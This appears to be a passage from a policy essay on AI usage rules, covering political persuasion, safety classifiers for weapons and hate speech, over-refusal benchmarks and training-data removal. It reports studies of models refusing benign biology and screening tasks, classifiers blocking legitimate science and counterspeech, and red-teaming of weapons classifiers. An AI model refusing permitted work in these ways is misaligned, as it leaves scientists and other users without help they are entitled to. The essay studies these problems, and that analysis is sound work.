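A general ban on false political claims would make the company a judge of political disputes. Anthropic's policy comes close, since it prohibits "false or misleading information" about candidates, parties and policies. Scanlon's later warning about political censors is a good reason to be wary of such a rule. A narrower rule would forbid the model to invent evidence. The candidate could still make a disputed claim about crime, but the model couldn't make up a statistic to support it. The narrower rule would address many of the errors found in the experiments, though it wouldn't affect the truthful letter to the neighbour.

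A candidate who uses a speechwriter doesn't hide where the speech comes from, because the candidate answers for every word. A company that invents local residents to post about a wind farm does hide the source. Each post may express an opinion that some real resident holds, but together the posts create false evidence about how many people hold it. A rule against inventing residents takes no side on wind farms, since the company can publish the same arguments under its own name.

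Disclosing that a message comes from an AI won't make people much harder to persuade. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and research hasn't found that labelling a message this way reduces its effect. The case for disclosure is that people are entitled to know who is addressing them.

**Personal targeting.** A rule against all tailoring of messages to their readers would forbid a condolence letter, or a father's plea to his son to stop drinking. The letter to the neighbour is wrong because it uses her fear to get her land. One test is whether the writer could explain his method to the reader without spoiling its effect. The father could tell his son that he mentioned the grandchildren because he thought they would matter to him, but the neighbour's correspondent could hardly tell her that he chose each sentence to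 make her feel like a burden.

OpenAI forbids using its services to "exploit people's vulnerabilities", which covers the letter. Anthropic's rule on manipulative techniques applies to products and services, so it may not cover one letter from a private person. Anthropic also forbids abusive practices that exploit individuals in a separate clause, but its examples are pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection. A model should refuse to help with the letter anyway, because the man has explained what he is trying to do.

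Sending a message to many people isn't wrong in itself, and charities do it with newsletters. But deception is worse when it reaches more people, and AI makes it easier both to deceive people and to reach many of them. Before releasing Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign by themselves. With safeguards removed, these two were the only models to complete more than half the tasks, though the company thought they would still need substantial human direction. With safeguards on, its latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

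None of these rules reliably stops an extremist recruitment pamphlet, because it could be truthful, openly signed and printed in small numbers. OpenAI has a separate rule against helping extremist agendas that promote violence. In its example, the model won't write a pamphlet to convince young people to join the Islamic State, but it offers to explain how such pamphlets work.

Complicity is a sufficient reason to refuse the pamphlet, so the refusal needn't conflict with tolerance for offensive opinion. But OpenAI's rule also forbids content that merely "praises" such an agenda. Read literally, the rule could stop a student from getting an essay in defence of an armed uprising, even though nobody is recruiting for the uprising.

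### Whether these rules leave opinion alone

Rules against concealing a message's origin or scale apply regardless of opinion, but they can still burden people who hold unpopular ones. Dissidents often have to hide who they are. The Federalist Papers appeared under the name "Publius", and in 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets. A company can respect this need for anonymity by distinguishing between a writer who withholds his name and one who pretends to be a thousand people. Anthropic's rule against concealing sponsorship doesn't clearly make that distinction. Read literally, it would require an exiled opposition party that pays for leaflets in its home country to name itself on them, which could endanger the people who hand them out.

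Limits on scale also favour campaigns that can afford staff, because a rich candidate can hire fifty people to write to voters while a poor one might rely on a model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. OpenAI's ban on honest campaign messages at scale is therefore hard to defend as a permanent rule. Giving society time to adapt is a reasonable ground for a temporary ban, but OpenAI hasn't said how long that period will last.

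Rules for users also don't restrict the company itself, whose chatbot reaches far more people than any network of fake accounts could. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT not to steer users by hiding relevant facts. Outsiders can partly check such promises. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent researchers regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its political answers.

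The hardest objection is that persuasion can be manipulative even when it is true and open. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion. The letter to the neighbour does this though it contains no lies. A campaign might do something similar with a clearly labelled chatbot that gives every voter the same true facts, but only those that help its candidate, and faster than voters can think about them.

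Advocates have always picked the facts that suit them, and voters can close the chat or ask the other side's chatbot. This is a good answer to the complaint that a chatbot presents facts selectively, but a weaker one to the complaint about its speed. When the AI had to write at the pace of coached debaters, it persuaded people no better than they did, which suggests that its advantage came from speed.

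A developer that allowed campaign chatbots could require them to write short replies at a human pace. Like a ban on loudspeakers at night, this would restrict how a campaign speaks but not what it says. But voters would learn less from each conversation, and a campaign could avoid the limit by running an open-weight model itself. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of a small open model's draft replies. This made the small model, which can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

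## How accurately classifiers apply the distinction

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and no company can have its staff read all their messages, so classifiers apply many of the rules on weapons, hate and harassment. They are fairly good at spotting help with weapons, a narrow subject that a company can describe in detail, but much worse at spotting hateful speech, partly because people disagree about what it is.

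### How a weapons classifier works

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its design. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a pair of classifiers that guard a Claude model against requests for help with chemical weapons. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the answer while the model is writing it. The researchers made them in five steps:

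1. They wrote lists of allowed and forbidden content in plain English, which they call a constitution (it is separate from Claude's behaviour specification of the same name). The allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals.
2. They had a model without safety training write questions and answers of both kinds.
3. They made more examples by translating and rewording these, and added ordinary harmless material.
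4. They trained the classifiers to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.
5. They set thresholds, the scores above which the system blocks an exchange.

The allowed list is as important as the forbidden one. A classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous. Adding harmless chemistry examples teaches it something closer to the difference between a topic and actionable detail.

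Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, among the longer conversations in one public collection, the share the system flagged could exceed the share the model already refused by at most half a percentage point.

An early prototype, designed with security as the priority, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The later chemical-weapons version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. This version also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. When the rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

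*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described a system that needs much less computation. Its first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The researchers estimate that a probe on one of Google's open models would need about 1/20,000 of the computation of a small separate classifier. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Because the probe only passes exchanges on, it can be oversensitive without annoying users.

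| | 2025 system | January 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| What checks every exchange | Two full classifiers | A probe |
| Share that gets a second check | None | About 5.5% |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 points more than without it | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | 23.7% on top of the model's own | About a thirtieth of the older design's |

The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% exaggerates the improvement in accuracy. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that figure, the new system cut refusals by about a third, a smaller gain than its reduction in running costs. Two intermediate designs refused even less traffic, under 0.04%, but testers found weaknesses in them at a higher rate.

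Paid testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the strict 2025 prototype and the 2026 system. They found some weaknesses but no method that reliably produced fully detailed answers to all the test questions.

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology and self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, small, fast classifiers pick out content on the subject, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner then judges it against a detailed policy. Because the first stage sorts by topic, questions about vaccines and weapons might both reach Safety Reasoner, which has to distinguish between them.

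### Ten real attempts in 100 million exchanges

Suppose that a model handles 100 million exchanges, and that ten of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic produces 50,000 flags. If its recall is 95%, it catches 9.5 of the ten attempts on average, so

*Precision = 9.5 ÷ 50,000 = 0.019%*

or about one real attempt in every 5,300 flags.

The classifier let 99.95% of the harmless exchanges through, but its precision is low because real attempts are so rare. Even with perfect recall, its precision would be only 0.02%. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag only 19 exchanges in 100 million.

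The wrongful blocks may still be well worth accepting. In the invented weapon example, a model raised the success rate of ten attackers from 1% to 3%, which added 2,000 expected deaths. If each of the ten exchanges would have given one attacker that help, the classifier prevents 1,900 expected deaths and wrongly blocks about 50,000 exchanges. Few people would object to about 26 wrongly blocked exchanges for each expected death prevented.

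A classifier that detects bigoted essays with the same error rates would wrongly block just as many exchanges, many of them lawful political speech. It would stop a handful of essays that users could almost certainly have written themselves.

Low precision also limits what a company should do after a flag. It can reasonably block one answer even if the chance that the user is dangerous is one in 5,300, but closing an account or calling the police on that evidence alone would be clearly unjustified. This supports Anthropic's rule that a block doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the policy. People could review the flags, but at two minutes each, 50,000 flags would take nearly 1,700 hours.

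The errors also fall unevenly, which the average rate doesn't show. Suppose one million of the 100 million exchanges concern chemistry or biology, and nearly all the false positives are among them. People asking about those subjects then face a false-positive rate of about 5%, a hundred times the average.

### The cost to legitimate science

Sharma and colleagues found similar unevenness in their own tests. Their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, an exam that runs from school to professional level. For GPQA, a set of very hard graduate-level questions, the figure was 26%. A working chemist might therefore find the classifiers very frustrating, even though the average user would hardly notice them.

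Models also refuse scientists' requests when no separate classifier is involved, and they do so very inconsistently. *RefusalBench* (May 2026) gave a panel of models the same biology research prompts, which its designers had sorted into benign, borderline and dual-use. Refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three of the models, including DeepSeek V3.2, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the benign prompts. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals can't have depended mainly on danger. All these models now have successors, which may behave differently.

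In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested whether language models could work as biosecurity screeners, checking protein or DNA sequences before anyone makes them. Real weapon agents would be too dangerous to use, so they substituted proteins that the public database UniProt labels as toxins. Most toxins are nothing like weapons, and researchers study many of them to develop drugs. Ali and colleagues mixed the toxins with harmless proteins and asked each model to allow, flag or reject every sequence. They separately counted the times a model declined to do the task at all.

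| Model | Toxins declined (of 100) | Harmless declined (of 100) | Toxins declined, larger test (of 482) | Harmless declined, larger test (of 362) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 37 | 399 | 136 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 | 18 | 368 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The requests the models declined came from a safety team that wanted help finding a toxin, not making one. Sonnet 5 declined more than a third of the time even when the protein was harmless. Few biologists ask a chatbot to judge a bare sequence, so these figures don't show how often the models refuse ordinary laboratory questions.

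A refusal rate means little unless the same test also measures what a model lets through. Haiku 4.5 never declined, so in the larger test it allowed all 482 toxins, often describing them as harmless proteins that fight microbes. Opus 4.8 was the best of the three at separating toxins from harmless proteins, and was about 11 times as likely to decline a toxin as a harmless protein.

The results also weren't stable. Opus 4.8 declined 18 of the 100 harmless proteins in the first, smaller test but only 24 of the 362 in the second, which included the same 100. Anthropic may have changed the model between the tests, or the difference may be partly chance, since each test ran each sequence only once per model.

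A small classifier that Ali and colleagues trained on numerical descriptions of proteins did much better, catching 72% of the toxins in the larger test while wrongly flagging 1.1% of the harmless proteins. The confidence interval for the 72% is wide, from 43% to 89%, and the researchers were testing their own tool. But it makes sense that a program trained on proteins would judge them better than a chatbot does, and a company could give its model access to one instead of relying on the model alone. Verified access would spare established laboratories many of these refusals, but it would not help the student or the retired chemist.

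### Hate speech is harder to label

Classifiers miss far more hate speech than weapons requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including small specialised classifiers and large general models asked to do the same job. GPT-5.2 caught 99% of requests about CBRN weapons but only 64% of hate speech. Llama Guard 4, Meta's open classifier, caught 77% of the weapons requests and 42% of the hate speech.

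The researchers had left out borderline examples, so subtle cases don't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that most of the hate speech examples were statements, while the weapons examples were requests. A model checking for harmful requests may classify a bigoted remark as an unpleasant opinion and not flag it. Whether that is a mistake depends on the company's policy, since a company that permits offensive opinions would want its classifier to leave many of them unflagged.

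Waibl and colleagues also tested how well the systems judge answers, but they left hate speech out of that test. They explained that models' replies to hateful statements tend to agree with them "without contributing new harmful information". Such replies contain hardly any uplift for a classifier to detect.

To train a hate-speech classifier, a developer usually pays people to label examples, and the labelers often disagree. One person finds a joke about a religion hateful and another finds it merely rude, and no experiment can show who is right. If three people split two to one and the developer keeps the majority's label, the classifier is trained to treat that label as correct, and its accuracy score measures how often it agrees with the majority. With a weapons protocol, an expert can at least work out whether the steps would succeed.

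Older classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more often than other tweets, partly because people who didn't know the dialect had labelled friendly remarks as offensive. Classifiers can make a similar mistake with reclaimed slurs, such as when gay friends use one affectionately with each other.

*Policy Over Purpose* (2026), a November audit of how classifiers handle reclaimed slurs, found that the classifiers' rules often leave such cases unclear. WildGuard, an open classifier, has a category for toxic language and hate speech but doesn't define it, and its verdicts don't include a message's category. Google's ShieldGemma has a public written policy, but it forbids racial slurs and permits positive references to protected groups, and a reclaimed slur can be both. Users of these systems have the same trouble as people trying to learn what a company's usage policy means by "hate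 speech".

### Quoting a slur to argue against it

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who says that Jews are greedy is using the stereotype, while a historian who explains that the stereotype is medieval and false is mentioning it. A classifier that reacts only to the words will flag both statements.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often this happened with the systems of the time. They paired hateful statements with rebuttals written by experts. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the rebuttals. When asked instead whether each text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged about 9% of them. The toxicity score from Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, wrongly flagged 20% of the rebuttals and missed 37% of the actual hate speech, so strictness alone doesn't explain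 its errors.

Across the study's hate and misinformation examples, GPT-4 flagged 16% of the rebuttals in which it had confused mention with use, compared with 5% of the others. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. These systems are all several years old, and newer ones probably do better.

Many people who challenge bigots are also rude to them, so a classifier that detects rudeness will flag their replies however well it recognizes quotation. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) examined replies that challenged people who had just joined hateful online groups. Removing the quoted passages and replacing common slurs with the word "person" barely changed the replies' toxicity scores.

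These errors affect people whom a hate-speech rule should protect or accommodate, such as the gay friends, the historian, and the teacher who wants a Nazi leaflet translated. A weapons classifier also blocks people it shouldn't, but a blocked chemist can usually find a textbook. Someone blocked while arguing in public may have lost the argument by the time anyone corrects the mistake.

### General guard models

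Developers also sell or give away general classifiers, often called guard models, that cover a dozen or more kinds of harm. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a November report by a guard model's developer, compared several of these models, each set to wrongly flag no more than 5% of safe items. The developer's own model caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful answers, while the next best caught about 66% of each. Answers were easier to judge than requests, at least for the developer's model, which supports OpenAI's decision to train its models to judge their own answers.

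A 5% false-positive rate would be far too high for a large chatbot's traffic. The table applies that rate to 100 million exchanges, assuming for illustration that one million of them actually break a rule, and compares the result with the weapons example.

| | Weapons classifier | General guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful exchanges | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Recall | 95% | 78.6% |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 9.5 | 786,000 |
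| Harmless exchanges flagged | About 50,000 | 4,950,000 |
| Precision | 0.02% | 14% |

The guard model has about 700 times the precision, yet it wrongly flags about a hundred times as many exchanges. A company that compared its classifiers by precision alone would identify the wrong one as the problem. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge than test items, so a real guard model might make fewer mistakes. But in *Exstill* (2026), another developer's comparison, three well-known guard models did worse than 5%, wrongly flagging 17.8% to 29.2% of the harmless items.

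A newer kind of classifier reads the policy each time it classifies content. In principle, a company that wants to be lenient about opinions can delete its rule on hateful views, keep its rule on threats and use the new policy the same day. A conventional classifier would need retraining on new examples.

OpenAI released two such models, with downloadable weights, in October 2025. Its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model labeled 46.3% of cases correctly in an internal test. The company's own Safety Reasoner reached only 52.2%. The test was strict because the model received several policies at once, and a case counted as correct only if the model was right about all of them. With five policies, for example, a model that judged each correctly 86% of the time would score about 47%.

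OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reads a policy, and that reading a policy is slow and expensive. A model that reads a policy is also limited by how clear the policy is. If a company bans "hateful behavior" without defining it, the model has to guess what the ban covers, just as users do.

The method Anthropic developed for weapons content can train a classifier for almost any rule. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses written lists of harmful and harmless content for 29 policies, including ones on terrorism and sexual images of children, but also on disinformation and "politically sensitive content". A very accurate classifier for politically sensitive content could still be harmful, because it would help governments that censor political speech do so more thoroughly.

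### What over-refusal tests measure

Over-refusal benchmarks are sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous. A typical one asks how to kill a process on a computer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several such tests in August 2026:

- On XSTest, one of the oldest, the models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts, so it can hardly tell good models from bad ones any more.
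- On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2%.
- On OR-Bench-Hard, which collects prompts that earlier models often refused, a classifier blocked Claude Opus 5's answers 17.4% of the time, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%.

In the Opus 5 result, a classifier outside the model caused about three-quarters of the lost answers, so a company can train a model to refuse less and still frustrate users. A benchmark that reported only the total would hide this. Some of the refusals may also have been correct, because models generated the prompts in OR-Bench and a few of the supposedly harmless ones ask for things a cautious company would withhold.

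A single over-refusal score mixes refusals of opinions with refusals of technical help, as a single "harmful content" threshold does. A model that refuses every bigoted essay but no chemistry questions could get the same score as one that does the reverse. A useful benchmark would report the two kinds of refusal separately and, like *RefusalBench*, break down the technical refusals by how dangerous the request is.

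Jordan's study comes close to testing whether anyone can apply that division. Pairs of models labelled each prompt "operational" if a full answer would give the user something to act on, such as a procedure or a script, or "inert" if it would give only an opinion or an explanation. Two OpenAI models agreed on 92% of 2,490 prompts. A pair from different companies agreed on only 75.9% of 399 cases, but those were difficult ones that a model had sometimes answered and sometimes refused. Models from one company may also make the same mistakes, so 92% probably overstates their accuracy.

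The tested models seemed to apply the same distinction. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that models had refused and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then consistently answered 263 of them, so those topics themselves were evidently not forbidden.

### Whether models represent harm separately from refusal

Over-refusal could occur because a model wrongly treats a harmless request as harmful, or because it represents the request as harmless and refuses anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of the second cause in versions of the open models Llama and Qwen.

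Researchers examined a model's internal activity at the last word of the user's request and again after the formatting marks that follow it. At the last word, requests clustered by whether they were harmful. After the formatting marks, they clustered by whether the model was going to refuse. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused were near other harmless requests at the last word, but near other refused requests after the formatting marks.

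To check that these signals were different, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. When they shifted the model's activity in the direction associated with harm, its answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". It usually still answered "No" when they shifted its activity in the direction associated with refusal, even though the same shift made it refuse ordinary requests.

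Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard from the harm signal, hoping to reduce false positives. On some tests it matched or beat a dedicated guard model. But *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), an October reply, compared it with the models' ordinary refusals at the same false-alarm rate. Latent Guard did worse than the refusals on all 12 models in the main comparison when it used the signal from the last word of the request, which is supposed to represent harm. It did better on all 12 when it used the later signal, which Zhao and colleagues associate with refusal. The two signals may well be distinct, but the harm signal isn't yet a reliable way to tell which refusals are mistakes.

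*HARC* (2026) tries to make refusals of harmful requests more dependable by fine-tuning a model so that the signals move together. This might also reduce refusals of harmless requests if the harm signal were accurate, but if it were inaccurate, the model would repeat the signal's errors more consistently.

A company that treats insults and nerve agents differently would need a separate signal for each, because both might set off a general signal for harm. Anthropic, for example, trained its probe to detect only help with CBRN weapons. The probe nearly matched a full classifier at stopping attacks, though it flagged more harmless science.

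### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to keep its model from learning the dangerous material. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%.

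The new model fails 19% of the hacking tasks instead of the 9.5% it otherwise would have, but it is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Removing material works badly for hacking because the skill is mostly ordinary programming used for a bad purpose. A model that can find and fix a flaw already has much of what it needs to exploit one. The method may work better for biological weapons, which depend more on particular facts that a developer could leave out, although a user could still supply some of those facts in a prompt.

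For open-weight models, removal has one big advantage over a classifier, because anyone running a model on their own machine can leave the classifier out but would have to retrain the model to restore the missing knowledge. People with enough skill and data can do that, so removal only makes misuse slower and more expensive.

Removing material from a model's training data affects all of its users. A company can switch off a classifier for a hospital's security team, but it can't give that team knowledge the model never learned. Changing a classifier's threshold also takes minutes, while undoing a decision about training data may require retraining the model.

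Removing training data makes even less sense for offensive speech. Deleting all the racist propaganda wouldn't stop the model from writing insults, which take no special knowledge. But it would make the model worse at translating the teacher's leaflet, and the model might not recognise new propaganda when a moderator asked about it.
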